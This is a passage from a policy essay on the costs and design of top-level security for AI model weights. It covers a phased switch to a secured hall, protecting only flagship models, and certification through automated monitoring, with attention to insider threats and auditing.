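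Under the SL5 Task Force's six-month plan, a lab would build the hall, order suitable chips and develop its vetting program years ahead. It could postpone the rules that slow researchers most, such as the ban on interactive coding.

This plan delays the loss of research speed but not most of the construction costs. The lab would also have to upgrade the hall regularly, because old chips would be little use in an emergency. The sensible way to avoid leaving those chips idle is to use the hall for ordinary work in the meantime.

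But if visitors and lightly vetted staff can enter the hall during two years of ordinary use, one of them could hide a device in a rack or alter a machine's firmware. Restricting access afterward wouldn't undo either. The lab would need to keep strict physical security from the first day and relax only the rules for software and research. Otherwise, it would have to inspect or replace a lot of hardware during the switch.

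If a lab waits until tests show that a model is dangerous, a spy may copy the weights before the six-month switch is complete. To avoid this, the lab would have to decide to switch before training began, when it could only guess the model's capabilities. Vetting would have to start even earlier if it took as long as a Top Secret clearance.

The plan still seems worthwhile, because an unprepared lab would need years instead of months. But a readiness certificate should require a rehearsal. The lab could move one model into the enclave and work under the full rules for a few weeks. That would test the plan and produce some of the missing evidence on research speed.

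### Fewer protected models

A lab can also cut costs by applying the strictest rules only to its most capable models. Researchers could then work freely on smaller models and move a method into the enclave once it was ready. The lab could stop protecting a model once an equally capable one was available for anyone to download. If that took a year, a lab with a new flagship every six months would have about two to protect at a time.

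This would save a lot of money and inconvenience. It would help less with research speed, because researchers usually most want to improve and study the newest model. The lab would also have to check that its unprotected models didn't have most of the protected model's abilities, which could happen, for instance, if it had trained them on that model's outputs.

### Measurements in place of documents

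GSA hopes the automated measurements in FedRAMP 20x, along with other changes, will cut authorization times by up to half, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026). Software could continuously check which accounts have access to model weights, whether the files are encrypted and how much data leaves the enclave. An assessor would learn more from a year of these records than from a written statement that the controls exist.

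Requiring past measurements could delay certification. If Class C's six-month rule applied to AI clusters, a new cluster might finish training a model before it qualified for a certificate. An assessor could instead issue a provisional certificate after testing the site, then confirm it once the site had collected enough measurements.

People also have to review the measurements. In the same audit, GAO found that four agencies had fully carried out continuous monitoring for only three of the eight cloud systems it examined, and that they didn't always review the security reports providers sent them. An intruder who controls a lab's systems might also falsify the data, so assessors would still need to visit and run their own tests.

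Automation can shorten an assessment and reduce the paperwork, but it would do little to reduce the largest burdens. A lab would still need the building, the chips and the vetted staff, and its researchers would still have to wait for signed code.
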